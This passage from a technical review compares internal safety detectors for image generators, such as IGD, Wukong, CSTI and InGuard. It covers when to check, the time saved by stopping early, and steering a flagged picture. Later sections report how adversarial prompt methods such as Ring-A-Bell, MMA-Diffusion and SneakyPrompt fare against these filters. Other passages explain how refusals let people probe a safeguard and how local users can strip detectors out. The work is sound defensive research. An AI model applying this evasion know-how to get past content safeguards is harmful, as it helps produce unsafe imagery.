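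InGuard blocks the most explicit prompts outright and lets harmless ones through unchanged. For prompts in between, it modifies the encoded text. The program replaces one token at a time, encodes the prompt again and measures how closely the result still matches a list of unsafe concepts. If the match drops sharply, the missing token probably carried the unsafe meaning. The program then replaces that token's vector p with a mixture,

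(1 − γ) · p + γ · p̂

where p̂ is the vector with the unsafe directions removed and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the token's score.

Among flagged prompts that originally led to unsafe pictures, this step made 30% of the pictures safe on HunyuanImage and 68% on a version of Flux 2. The other three generators were in between, so many unsafe pictures remain for the second check to catch.

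### InGuard's picture stage

The second check runs after 4 of 9 steps on Z-Image-Turbo and 5 of 10 on three other models. The program estimates the clean latent from the velocity the network has just predicted, which takes only a few extra arithmetic operations. An image classifier then judges the estimate without decoding it into pixels.

This is possible because a latent is laid out much like a picture, as a grid with several values at each position, for example 16 instead of a pixel's three colour values. InGuard adapts ConvNeXt-Base, an image network with 89 million parameters, by replacing only the first layer so that it accepts latents. The other layers start with weights learned from photographs. Because latents don't look like photographs, InGuard then trains the network in two stages.

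The first stage teaches the network to read latents and uses no safety labels. It starts from ordinary photographs in a public collection, OpenImages. One copy of the network, the teacher, processes the photograph itself and stays frozen. The other, the student, processes the same photograph after the VAE encoder has turned it into a latent. Training adjusts the student to minimise

1 − cos(f_student, f_teacher)

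plus similar terms for the intermediate layers. Here f is the list of features that each network computes, and cos is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The student thus learns to extract from a latent what the teacher extracts from a picture. Encoding a photograph is 48 to 139 times faster than generating a new picture, so this stage can use a great many examples.

In the second stage, the student learns to recognise unsafe content from clean-latent estimates taken from real generation runs. A vision-language model labelled these estimates by classifying the finished pictures. The team deliberately included borderline cases, such as suggestive pictures without nudity. They checked about 1,000 labels by hand and found more than 98% correct.

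The first stage helps most when labelled data are scarce. On Z-Image-Turbo, it raised average F1 from 86.6% to 90.2% with 5,000 labelled examples, but only from 92.1% to 92.9% with 50,000. Training on 5,000 examples with the first stage worked about as well as training on 20,000 without it.

The table compares the final detector with the same kind of network trained on finished pictures. The scores are averages over pornography, gore and the cartoon characters.

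| Generator | Steps completed at the check | F1 on the estimate | F1 on the finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 4 of 9 | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 5 of 10 | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| InternVL-U | 9 of 20 | 89.6% | 91.3% |

On the other two generators, the gap was less than one percentage point. This comparison is more informative than FlowGuard's because the competing image classifier had suitable training. It suggests that halfway through generation, the clean-latent estimate contains nearly all the information that such a classifier can use. However, the cartoon characters contribute a third of the average and may be easier to recognise than borderline nudity.

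InGuard's choice of network may also be relevant to FlowGuard, which uses ViT-B/16. On Z-Image-Turbo latents, ConvNeXt-Base scored 92.1% without the first training stage, while ViT-B/16 scored 85.0%. With the first stage, the gap shrank to less than two points.

The complete InGuard system returned a safe picture or blocked the request in 97.9% to 98.8% of cases, about the same as a conventional combination of prompt filter and image filter. It blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the conventional combination. This difference doesn't show that the latent detector itself makes fewer errors, because the two systems used different thresholds and the conventional one blocked all prompts above a fairly low risk level, while InGuard tried to modify most of them first.

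### A small probe that imitates a pixel-space detector

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, needed a safety score every few steps, as input to a policy that steers the picture away from unsafe content. They started with a slow but direct method. At each check, the program computes the clean-latent estimate, decodes it with the VAE decoder and runs two existing detectors on the picture, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. The combined score is

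s = 0.4 · s_NudeNet + 0.6 · s_moderation

They then trained a small convolutional network, the probe, to predict this score from the clean-latent estimate and the step number. It has about 400,000 parameters and replaces both the decoder and the calls to OpenAI at each check. The training data came from 5,000 generation runs, with prompts from I2P and MSCOCO.

The probe's loss has two parts. The first trains it to score on the right side of 0.5, and the second, with a tenth of the weight, trains it to match the slow method's exact score. If the slow method gives 0.8 and the probe gives 0.7, the first part is −log(0.7) = 0.36 and the second is 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.001. Training therefore puts much more emphasis on which side of 0.5 the score falls than on its exact value.

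The probe agreed closely with the slow method. Its AUROC was 0.96, it missed 4% of the cases that the slow method marked as unsafe, and its scores differed from the slow method's by 0.03 on average. The AUROC fell to 0.94 when the steering policy, which changes the latents, was active.

These figures measure agreement with the slow method at the same step, not with a judgment of the finished picture. If NudeNet finds nothing in a blurred early picture, the probe learns to label that picture safe, even if it ends up showing a nude. FlowGuard and InGuard avoid this problem by labelling early states according to the finished picture. The probe also learns to miss what its teacher models miss, as Han and Lee acknowledge. The paper calls one of those teachers, OpenAI's model, "text-moderation-latest", which suggests a model for text, and doesn't explain how it scored pictures.

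Han and Lee report how similar the decoded estimate is to the finished picture, as measured by CLIP, but give no accuracy for individual steps. The similarity rose steadily on all three Stable Diffusion versions tested, passing 0.90 at about step 35 of 50 and 0.95 at about step 40. These steps are later than the checks in FlowGuard and InGuard. An earlier check can still work because a detector doesn't need an estimate that matches the finished picture exactly, but the similarity curve can't show how early the probe becomes reliable.

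### One classifier for many generators

A provider that offers several generators has to train a separate noise or activation detector, such as IGD, Wukong or CSTI, for each one, because the detector's inputs differ between generators.

Decoding into pixels removes this obstacle, because a picture from any generator is made of red, green and blue values. FlowGuard therefore keeps one classifier and fits only the small linear map for each new model. To fit the map, the operator needs some latents and the pictures decoded from them, but no labelled unsafe examples. The operator can also change the policy for all generators at once by retraining the shared classifier.

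Han and Lee's probe and InGuard lack this advantage because they use clean-latent estimates without decoding them. Latents differ between models in what their values mean and in how many values each position has, with four in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 16 in Stable Diffusion 3. Both systems therefore need a separately trained detector for each generator. InGuard leaves unseen generators to future work.

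FlowGuard's shared classifier had an average TPR of 90% on the generators used in training and 76% on new ones. It missed about a third of the unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5. Precision stayed above 83% on both, so the classifier was probably giving unsafe pictures from these models lower scores than usual. If so, a lower threshold for each model would catch some of the missed pictures but raise more false alarms, and choosing the threshold would require a small set of labelled pictures.

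Even after latents are converted to pixels, the amount of noise at a given step can still differ between models. At step 20 of 50, Stable Diffusion 1.5 mixes about 0.4 of the picture with 0.9 of the noise, while a flow-matching model with evenly spaced steps mixes 0.4 with 0.6. A shared classifier might transfer better if the operator matched noise levels instead of step numbers, or decoded the clean-latent estimate, which has most of the noise removed. FlowGuard's linear map could decode that estimate with just as little compute, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

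## When to decide, what stopping early saves and what follows a flag

### How much the early steps settle

A check at step 5 or 10 can work only if the early steps largely determine what the picture will show. Liu, Zhang and Long swapped a bloody prompt for a harmless one after the first step, and the picture still contained blood, which illustrates how much one step can influence the result.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. With Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, a change in the clean-latent estimate at step 1 carries over into the next latent with a weight of about 0.009. Classifier-free guidance multiplies the prompt's contribution, and a typical scale of 7.5 raises that weight to about 0.07. In training examples at the next noise level, the real picture has a weight of about 0.09. One guided step therefore leaves a trace of the bloody scene almost as strong as those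 the network learned to detect in training, and later steps can build on it.

Unsafe content can also enter late in generation. Han and Lee started Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a harmless prompt, then switched to an unsafe one partway through and perturbed the latent at the same moment to make the result as unsafe as possible. The share of unsafe pictures was 60% when they did this after 15 of the 50 steps, 72% after 25 and 65% after 35, compared with 44% without the attack. A single check at step 10 would have come too early in all three cases. But users of a hosted generator can't normally change the prompt or the latent during a run, so a provider can still learn a lot from the early steps.

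### Which step works best

Studies of different detectors disagree about the best moment to decide.

| Detector | What it reads | Source of the labels | Results by step, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | Predicted noise | Prompt collection | Groups most distinct in the first few steps, then merge (plots only) |
| IGD | Predicted noise | Prompt collection | Accuracy 91% at step 5, 81% at step 15, 90% at step 50 |
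| CSTI | Activations with the prompt minus those without | Prompt collection | TPR 87% at step 5, 92% at step 15 |
| Wukong | Activations late in the U-Net | Finished picture | AUROC above 0.7 at step 1, highest within ten steps |
| FlowGuard | Noisy latent, decoded into a rough picture | Finished picture | F1 0.75 at the earliest steps, 0.95 at the end |

The prompt shapes the predicted noise most strongly at the start, before the latent shows the picture. This would explain why NDM's two groups merge and why IGD gets worse after step 5.

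It doesn't explain why IGD then recovers.

| Step | IGD accuracy | IGD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.96% | 95.48% |
| 10 | 84.47% | 92.05% |
| 15 | 80.76% | 88.28% |
| 20 | 83.62% | 91.21% |
| 30 | 85.01% | 92.96% |
| 40 | 88.18% | 95.33% |
| 50 | 90.26% | 96.16% |

Accuracy drops between steps 5 and 15 by 132 prompts out of 1,294, which is too many to be chance. Steps 5 and 50 differ in accuracy by only nine prompts, and the AUROC is higher at step 50. The recovery may be due to traces of fine texture in late noise predictions. The unsafe prompts come from a gallery of AI-generated art and the harmless ones describe photographs, so texture could reveal which collection a prompt came from. Yang, Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

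Giving the classifier combinations of three steps made it no more accurate than giving it step 5 alone. Using all the steps raised accuracy to 97.04%, with 38 errors instead of 117, but that version can't stop generation early because it has to wait for step 50.

It is also unclear which end IGD counts steps from. In the paper's text, step 5 is early and step 50 is late, and step 5 was chosen to allow early intervention. In the formulas, however, the step number falls as the image gets cleaner. If the experiments followed the formulas, IGD would decide when the image was nearly finished, and its best AUROC would come from the start of generation. The text is probably right, since a detector meant to save time is unlikely to run as late as the 45th step, but only the code could confirm this.

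Results for CSTI, as well as IGD, support early detection. Li, Wu and colleagues found that CSTI, using only step 5, caught an average of 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts across five generators, at a 5% false-positive rate. The test sets included adversarial prompts. Using only step 15 instead raised the overall average from about 87% to 92.2%, and combining steps 5, 10 and 15 raised it to 94.5% with fewer false alarms. CSTI may do well early because subtracting the run without the prompt removes much of the noise. Li, Wu and colleagues tested no step after 15, so later steps might improve detection further.

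When the labels come from the prompts, these figures show how early a detector can recognise a type of request. Predicting the individual picture is harder, because the label can change with the seed. Wukong's results at step 1 are consistent with this, with an AUROC above 0.7 on all three datasets, while the best prompt filter scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on the same kind of labels. By step 10, Wukong scored higher than that filter on all three. This suggests that it was no longer relying on the prompt alone, although its use of the prompt may also have improved.

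FlowGuard also predicts the finished picture, but it has to recognise content through noise that clears only gradually, so its detection keeps improving until the end of generation. The reason Wukong's detection peaks within ten steps is less clear. Wukong reads a layer near the network's output, and that layer may deal mainly with texture once the layout is set.

### How much time early stopping saves

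Li, Wu and colleagues measured how long each generator took to finish a picture and how long it took to stop after CSTI's decision at step 15.

| Generator | Full run | Stopped after step 15 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.7 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 70% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.6 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 72% |
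| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.2 seconds | 8.2 seconds | 61% |
| Z-Image | 62.4 seconds | 23.5 seconds | 62% |

Stopping at step 15 skips the final decoding and 70% of the denoising steps. It saves less than 70% of the time for the two transformers at the bottom. Their timings imply roughly 2.6 and 6.8 seconds of fixed work per picture, such as encoding the prompt, that stopping early doesn't avoid.

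These savings apply only to pictures that the detector stops. The average saving is

share of pictures stopped × time saved on each

A provider that stops 5% of its pictures early saves between 3.1% and 3.6% of its computing time, compared with finishing every picture and then checking it. A prompt filter saves more on the requests it refuses, because the generator never starts. Many of the stopped pictures can be harmless. If 10 in 1,000 requests are unsafe, a detector with a 5% false positive rate stops about 50 harmless pictures and at most 10 unsafe ones. A user whose harmless picture is stopped will probably try again, which uses up the time saved.

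The check also takes time on the pictures it lets through. Li, Wu and colleagues don't report how long this takes for CSTI, but Liu, Zhang and Long timed each part of Wukong on one graphics card.

| Part | Time |
|---|---|
| Setting up | 0.401 seconds |
| One denoising step | 0.140 seconds |
| Wukong's classifier | 0.124 seconds |
| Decoding the picture | 0.457 seconds |

A full run of 50 steps without Wukong therefore takes 0.401 + 50 × 0.140 + 0.457 = 7.86 seconds. A run that Wukong stops during step 10 takes 1.90 seconds, which saves 5.96 seconds, or 76%. Every accepted picture takes 0.124 seconds longer. If Wukong stops 5% of pictures, the average saving is

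0.05 × 5.96 − 0.95 × 0.124 = 0.18 seconds

or 2.3% of a full run. The provider breaks even when Wukong stops about 2% of pictures. Below that, the check costs more time than it saves, unless it replaces an image filter that also takes time.

Liu, Zhang and Long claim a speedup of more than five times, comparing 1.9 seconds for Wukong with "over 10 seconds" for generating a picture and then filtering it. Their component timings give 7.86 seconds before filtering, so the image filter would have to take more than two seconds. The speedup also applies only to how soon the provider gets a verdict. Users whose pictures pass the check wait slightly longer than they would without it.

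Early stopping can also reduce memory use. On Stable Diffusion XL, peak memory was 18.5 GiB for a full run and 7.1 GiB for a stopped one, most likely because the stopped run never used the decoder. On the two transformers, stopping early made no difference to peak memory. A provider still needs enough memory to finish the pictures it accepts, so it can't buy graphics cards with less memory.

Deciding at step 5 instead of step 15 skips ten more steps on each stopped picture, but if the provider stops 5% of pictures, this saves only 1% of its total denoising work. CSTI would also miss about 13% of unsafe prompts instead of 5.5%. Most providers would probably do better to wait for the more accurate decision. Deciding earlier makes more sense for a service that receives many unsafe requests, or for video, where every step takes far more computation.

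### Fast models and image editing

Stopping early saves less time on models that need only a few steps. InGuard checks Z-Image-Turbo after four of its nine steps, so a stop skips at most 56% of the denoising for that image. If 5% of images are stopped, that is at most 2.8% of all denoising. A four-step model checked after two steps would save 2.5% at the same stop rate. These percentages are close to those for 50-step models, but Z-Image-Turbo takes only about 5 seconds per image, so a stop saves less than 3 seconds. A stop on the full Z-Image saved 39 seconds in the CSTI test. A single-step model can only be checked after its one step, when stopping would save just the decoding.

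With fast models, the better reason to use an internal check may be that the check itself needs little computation. A small classifier that runs on the latent could replace a large image filter even if it never stopped generation early.

Image editing poses a different problem because the user supplies a picture as well as a written instruction. When Flux generates a picture from text, the prompt has most of its influence in the first few steps. But when Yang, Li and colleagues measured attention in FLUX.1-kontext, an editing version of Flux, the reference picture was the main influence for most of the process. The written instruction mattered less, and the output drew mainly on itself only in the last few steps.

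In image editing, content from an unsafe reference picture can keep entering the output long after an early check. A check at step 5 might miss content that becomes visible later, and the effect of steering at step 5 might fade. Yang, Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that unsafe areas can be located early in both text-to-image generation and editing. Their method removed unwanted content in 91% of text-to-image cases and 77% of editing cases, so editing seems harder, although the gap could come from either the detection or the removal.

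A provider can run an ordinary image filter on the reference picture before editing starts. But the filter passes a harmless photograph even if the user asks the model to undress the person in it, which is the kind of use the EU's ban targets. The attention study focused on unsafe references, so it provides little evidence of how early a detector could recognise such an edit.

### Steering the picture instead of stopping it

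A provider doesn't have to refuse a request after a flag. It can also let generation continue and steer the picture away from the unsafe content. NDM does this in two ways. One is negative guidance, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with a description of what the picture should avoid:

ε̃ = ε(neg) + γ · (ε(c) − ε(neg))

In the first section's example, guidance turned a prediction of 0.3 into 0.95. If the prediction for the negative prompt is 0.32, negative guidance gives 0.32 − 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.17, which removes the strong push towards the requested picture. Sun and colleagues had a language model write a separate negative prompt for each request, because a general word such as "nudity" wasn't always enough.

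NDM also changes the starting noise. For each meaningful word in the prompt, it adds up the cross-attention weights in the region that the word controls most strongly. It then adjusts the noise, for at most 30 rounds, until the largest of these sums falls to 70% of its original value. This restarts generation, but NDM discards only one step because it decides at step 1.

Sun and colleagues tested these responses on the sexual prompts from I2P, using NudeNet to judge the pictures.

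| Response | Prompts that still gave a sexual picture |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| Fixed negative prompt | 33.1% |
| Negative prompt written for the request | 28.8% |
| Adjusted starting noise | 31.2% |
| Written negative prompt and adjusted noise | 9.7% |
| Refusal | 6.2% |

Refusal works best, and its true rate of sexual pictures is probably below 6.2%. That figure is the share of prompts that NDM failed to flag, and some of those would have produced harmless pictures. The figures for steering may be slightly too favourable, because Sun and colleagues chose the 70% target using I2P itself. The gap was much wider on MMA, a collection of adversarial prompts. Refusal missed 4.0% of them, while steering still produced sexual pictures for 31.7%. NDM evidently flagged nearly all of these prompts but often couldn't steer them to a harmless result.

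Steering also takes longer, at 15.3 seconds per picture compared with 12.2 without safeguards. Because NDM flagged few of the harmless captions in the quality test, that test doesn't show how good the steered pictures look. This matters most to users whose requests the detector flags by mistake.

Detect-and-Guide adjusts its steering to the unsafe areas that its attention maps find. The policy that Han and Lee trained with reinforcement learning instead decides how strongly to steer at every fifth step. At each of these steps, the program compares two directions, the one in which the user's prompt moves the predicted noise and the one in which an unsafe concept would move it. Where the two agree, it takes the smaller movement, d, and removes part of it:

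ε̃ = ε_base − κ · a · d

Here ε_base is the ordinary guided prediction, κ is a fixed maximum strength and a is a number from 0 to 1 that a small network outputs. If the prompt moves a value by 0.10 and the unsafe concept moves it by 0.06, d is 0.06. If they move it in opposite directions, d is 0 and the value doesn't change. The program also ignores values that the unsafe concept moves by less than 0.05.

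Training rewards the small network when the unsafe score falls from one check to the next, and penalises it for steering hard or moving far from the original picture. A final reward is based on the finished picture's safety, appearance and match to the prompt. Without it, the pictures were almost as safe but worse in quality, with an FID of 18.4 instead of 15.8. The unmodified model scored 14.4, and five rival methods scored between 16.4 and 18.8.

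The policy roughly halved the share of unsafe pictures from plain prompts, from 41% to 21% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 44% to 23% on Stable Diffusion 3. SAFREE, an existing method that needs no training, matched both results. One picture in five is a high failure rate for a safeguard. The pictures were also scored by the same two detectors used to train the policy, though Han and Lee report a further check with a classifier they hadn't used in training.

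Repeated checks help when unsafe content enters late. In the test with the switched prompt, the policy reduced the unsafe share from 60% to 28% when the switch came after 15 steps, but only from 65% to 48% when it came after 35, which left few steps to correct the picture.

### Other responses to a flag

A provider can also finish a flagged picture and pass it to an image filter. This gives up the time savings, but it avoids refusing a request because of one uncertain early score. For example, if IGD's threshold were set to catch 95% of unsafe prompts, it would also flag 26% of harmless ones. Refusing all of these would be unacceptable for most services. If the provider sent the flagged pictures to an image filter instead, most harmless pictures would still reach their users, and the filter would examine only about a quarter of the harmless pictures. However, the 5% of unsafe prompts that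 IGD missed would get no second check. The provider could also stop pictures with very high scores and send only those with intermediate scores to the filter.

Restarting with a new seed might work for requests that lead to unsafe pictures only occasionally. Suppose each seed has a 40% chance of an unsafe picture, which is about the average for I2P prompts that produce any. If the detector made no mistakes, three seeds in a row would all fail only 6% of the time, and with Wukong each failed attempt would take less than two seconds. Restarting wouldn't help with explicit requests, for which nearly every seed gives an unsafe picture.

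One argument against visible refusals is that they give information to people trying to get around the safeguard. A refusal confirms that the detector caught a prompt, so someone who tries many prompts can gradually learn what passes. A refusal that arrives after two seconds also reveals that the check ran during generation, unless the provider delays the message. Steering reveals less, but a person who asked for a nude and receives a clothed figure can still guess what happened. Steering also hides the decision from honest users, who might think the model misunderstood them and would have no reason to appeal. Limiting the number of flagged requests per account would make repeated attempts harder without misleading anyone.

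### Who can use these checks

The company that runs the generator can add an internal check and change its policy without changing the model. Liu, Zhang and Long point out that some commercial services allow NSFW pictures only for paying subscribers. Such a service could switch the detector off for those users, whereas removing unsafe concepts from the model would restrict every user.

The company then has to maintain the detector, because a new version of the generator would probably require new training data and a new threshold. Li, Wu and colleagues used 200 harmless prompts to set the threshold for each CSTI detector. A business that buys pictures through another company's interface can add such a check only if that company gives it access to the generator's internal values.

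Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can remove the detector, because it is a separate program and the generator works just as well without it. The safety checker distributed with Stable Diffusion has the same weakness. Developers who want a safeguard to stay with a downloaded model have to build it into the weights, for example by removing unsafe concepts. According to Liu, Zhang and Long, this can reduce the quality of ordinary pictures and still leaves the model open to adversarial prompts. A determined user can also retrain the weights.

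## How well detection holds against adversarial prompts

Adversarial prompts often get past prompt filters, which check only the text. Yang and colleagues, who developed IGD, argue that a detector inside the generator is harder to evade. A successful prompt must still make the model draw the unsafe picture, however it is worded, so the model's internal values should resemble those for a plain unsafe prompt.

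### The convergence argument

The formula for predicted noise in "Classifying the predicted noise" supports this argument. When two prompts share a noisy latent, their predicted noise differs only through the average picture the model might draw for each. A plain prompt and an adversarial one therefore give nearly the same predicted noise if they lead to similar pictures, even if their text encodings are very different.

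The argument is strongest at the end of generation, when the latent has to contain the unsafe picture. At step 5, the average still covers many possible pictures. If an adversarial prompt produces a nude for only half of the seeds, its early average lies between a nude and whatever the other seeds produce, and a detector may miss it.

Yang and colleagues took sexual prompts from I2P and made an adversarial version of each. They ran both sets through Stable Diffusion 1.5, then drew one t-SNE map of the encoded prompts and another of the predicted noise. The plain and adversarial prompts formed separate groups on the map of encodings but overlapped heavily on the map of predicted noise. Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained only on plain prompts can also catch adversarial ones.

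The overlap is hard to interpret because the maps include no harmless prompts. Early predicted noise is mostly a copy of the noisy latent, so two groups might overlap because the prompt has little effect on the predicted noise. In Yang and colleagues' other maps, bicycles and nudity separate, which makes this explanation less likely. Tests of trained classifiers are better evidence, because a classifier has to separate adversarial prompts from harmless ones.

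### IGD's results

Most of the adversarial prompts in the detector papers come from Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt, P4D and DiffZOO, which all test whether unsafe requests can get past existing safeguards.

Yang and colleagues applied these five methods to 200 sexual prompts from I2P and paired the results with equal numbers of MSCOCO captions. They trained IGD without adversarial prompts. The table compares IGD with the study's two best prompt filters.

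| Test prompts | IGD, AUROC | GuardT2I, AUROC | OpenAI moderation, AUROC | IGD, FPR at 95% TPR | GuardT2I, FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P sexual (plain) | 98.00% | 92.09% | 89.80% | 6.00% | 32.00% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 98.25% | 97.31% | 91.48% | 7.50% | 10.50% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 99.02% | 97.60% | 99.97% | 6.09% | 6.09% |
| SneakyPrompt | 97.81% | 96.11% | 85.36% | 7.50% | 20.00% |
| P4D | 97.45% | 98.33% | 94.37% | 7.50% | 4.50% |
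| DiffZOO | 97.44% | 95.58% | 94.06% | 8.29% | 18.98% |
| Average | 98.00% | 96.17% | 92.51% | 7.15% | 15.35% |

IGD's average accuracy was 93.77%. At its standard threshold, it missed about 4% of the unsafe prompts and flagged about 9% of the captions.

The average includes the 200 original I2P prompts, which are not adversarial. Without them, IGD's average AUROC is still 98.0%, but GuardT2I's rises from 96.2% to 97.0%, so IGD's lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.0. GuardT2I outperformed IGD on P4D, and OpenAI's service outperformed IGD on Ring-A-Bell with an AUROC of 99.97%. That score means the Ring-A-Bell prompts hid almost nothing from OpenAI's filter, even though they count as adversarial.

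GuardT2I's average accuracy was 65.47%, far below IGD's. GuardT2I's AUROC is high, so most of this gap probably comes from the choice of threshold.

The 200 plain sexual prompts used in this test may overlap with IGD's training data. IGD missed 2.5% of them, but 12% of the 100 sexual prompts in the main test of plain prompts. Both samples come from the same category of I2P, and chance would rarely produce such a large difference. Yang and colleagues say that the 200 prompts don't overlap with the plain test prompts, but their description of this test doesn't mention the training set, which also contains 200 sexual prompts from I2P. If the two sets overlap, IGD was trained on the plain versions of some of the adversarial prompts, which would make those prompts easier to catch.

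IGD performed similarly on two other versions of Stable Diffusion, with average AUROCs of 98.60% on version 1.4 and 97.51% on version 2.1. The largest change was for Ring-A-Bell on version 2.1, where the FPR at 95% TPR rose from 6% to 23%.

### Wukong, NDM and InGuard

For Wukong, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion and 200 each from SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell. They generated one picture per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL and had a vision-language model label the picture. A prompt therefore counted as unsafe only if the model labeled its picture unsafe.

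| Detector | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.2502 | 0.1845 | 0.3269 |
| Latent Guard | 0.3721 | 0.3525 | 0.3822 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.6513 | 0.5787 | 0.5928 |
| Wukong | 0.8338 | 0.8794 | 0.9175 |

The paper reports these figures as AUROCs. Wukong scored 0.8765 on plain I2P prompts, slightly lower on MMA-Diffusion, and higher on Ring-A-Bell.

But the word list's scores don't look like AUROCs. The paper attributes them to adversarial prompts containing no banned words, so that the list is right only when the picture happens to be harmless. A list that flags nothing has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but this one scored 0.25 on MMA-Diffusion. The explanation fits accuracy much better. If the scores are accuracies, about 75% of the MMA-Diffusion pictures were unsafe, and a detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.75 on that collection,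 0.82 on SneakyPrompt and 0.67 on Ring-A-Bell. Wukong still did better on all three, but its advantage on the first two would be small.

NDM, the linear detector for sexual content, flagged 96.0% of 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, 95.5% and 93.5% of two sets of 200 SneakyPrompt prompts, and 94.9% of 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts. Sun and colleagues fitted the detector only on plain I2P prompts and captions, so these results also support the convergence argument. Like NDM's results on plain prompts, they don't include a false positive rate. The word list in the same test caught between 39% and 46% of the SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion prompts, so many of these prompts still contained banned words.

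Huang and colleagues claim that UniNDM, NDM's successor, handles adversarial prompts substantially better than earlier methods, for both U-Nets and transformers. The earlier methods named in the abstract, such as Safe Latent Diffusion, steer or edit the model, so the claim is probably more about the whole system than its detector.

InGuard's detector has no comparable result. The Alibaba team tested it on prompts that a vision-language model wrote to describe real pictures, and *InGuard* lists robustness to adversarial rewriting as a next step.

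### Seven detectors on five generators

The CSTI study by Li and colleagues, whose results on plain prompts appear in earlier sections, has the broadest comparison. Its full test covers six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts. The table shows the average TPR at 5% FPR, with nudity and violence weighted equally.

| Detector | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | SD XL | SD 3.5 Medium | Z-Image |
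|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 24.95% | 24.95% | 24.95% | 24.95% | 24.95% |
| Latent Guard | 40.27% | 40.31% | 42.00% | 42.82% | 41.19% |
| GuardT2I | 39.99% | 39.87% | 40.71% | 41.76% | 40.34% |
| DAG (detection only) | 49.31% | 54.04% | 42.71% | 60.01% | 55.41% |
| Wukong | 84.18% | 86.88% | 80.03% | 77.56% | 76.19% |
| IGD | 90.80% | 87.05% | 83.81% | 75.92% | 79.76% |
| CSTI | 94.86% | 94.76% | 94.75% | 92.39% | 95.75% |

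SD stands for Stable Diffusion. The text classifier has the same score everywhere because it uses only the prompt.

Equal weighting puts detectors built mainly for sexual content at a disadvantage. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, GuardT2I caught 59% of the nudity prompts and 21% of the violence prompts. The averages also include the plain I2P prompts. The next table covers four sets of adversarial prompts. Each cell gives the TPRs of IGD, Wukong and CSTI, in that order, rounded to whole percentages.

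| Generator | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | MMA-Diffusion, nudity | P4D, nudity | Ring-A-Bell, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 97 / 80 / 100 | 94 / 85 / 96 | 96 / 90 / 96 | 97 / 94 / 100 |
| SD 1.5 | 92 / 87 / 100 | 88 / 78 / 90 | 94 / 95 / 96 | 91 / 87 / 100 |
| SD XL | 94 / 80 / 100 | 73 / 82 / 92 | 84 / 93 / 96 | 91 / 77 / 99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 90 / 86 / 99 | 59 / 71 / 78 | 70 / 79 / 91 | 90 / 82 / 97 |
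| Z-Image | 77 / 92 / 99 | 37 / 96 / 93 | 82 / 86 / 93 | 86 / 71 / 99 |

IGD does well on the two oldest generators but worse on newer ones, especially with MMA-Diffusion prompts. Its TPR on those prompts falls from 93.79% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 36.85% on Z-Image. CSTI does much better on the newer generators, although it still misses more than a fifth of the MMA-Diffusion prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5. CSTI had the highest TPR in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and prompt collection, and IGD, Wukong and DAG each had the highest in one of the other three.

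CSTI's largest lead over IGD came on a nudity collection labeled "Custom", which the paper doesn't describe. CSTI caught at least 98% of these prompts on every generator, while IGD caught only 36.49% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. CSTI would still lead without this collection, since leaving it out would raise IGD's average on that generator from 76% to 79% and lower CSTI's only slightly.

Adversarial prompts were sometimes easier to detect than plain ones. CSTI detected between 97% and 100% of the adversarial violence prompts, but only 83% to 92% of the plain violence prompts from I2P. This may be because the adversarial prompts affect the picture more strongly. Without safeguards, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a sexual picture for 90.9% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts in Sun and colleagues' test, compared with 60.7% of the sexual prompts from I2P.

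### How far the studies agree

Li and colleagues ran all the rival detectors themselves, and any mistake in adapting them would make CSTI look better. The risk is greatest for the two transformers, where IGD and Wukong did worst. Li and colleagues also compared CSTI's layers on prompt collections that included adversarial prompts, and if they used those results to choose the layers, CSTI's scores are somewhat too high.

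On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at least, an outside test supports the IGD developers' finding that their method resists adversarial prompts. Yang and colleagues, who developed IGD, found that it caught 95% of P4D prompts at a 7.5% false positive rate (FPR), and Li and colleagues later found that it caught 93.59% at a 5% FPR. The two studies' results for Ring-A-Bell were also close. For MMA-Diffusion, the outside test was less favourable, with 87.85% caught at a 5% FPR compared with 95% at 7.5% in the original study.

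The two studies report very different detection rates for GuardT2I. In Yang and colleagues' test, it caught 95% of the P4D prompts at a 4.5% FPR. In Li and colleagues' test, it caught only 46.91% at a 5% FPR on the same generator. One group may have run GuardT2I incorrectly, or the prompts may have differed.

Results for methods that remove concepts from the model vary even more. Yang and colleagues found that 71% of Ring-A-Bell prompts still led to nudity with ESD, one of these methods, while Sun and colleagues found 6%. Both studies used NudeNet to judge the images, but they used different numbers of prompts and may have used different NudeNet settings. Results from different papers therefore aren't directly comparable, even when the prompt sets have the same name.

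### Transferred prompts and attackers who know the detector

The adversarial prompt collections and the methods behind them date from 2024 or earlier, before IGD, NDM, Wukong and CSTI existed. The prompts target prompt filters, edited models or unprotected generators. When an internal detector catches one, it shows that an attack designed for a different target didn't transfer to that detector.

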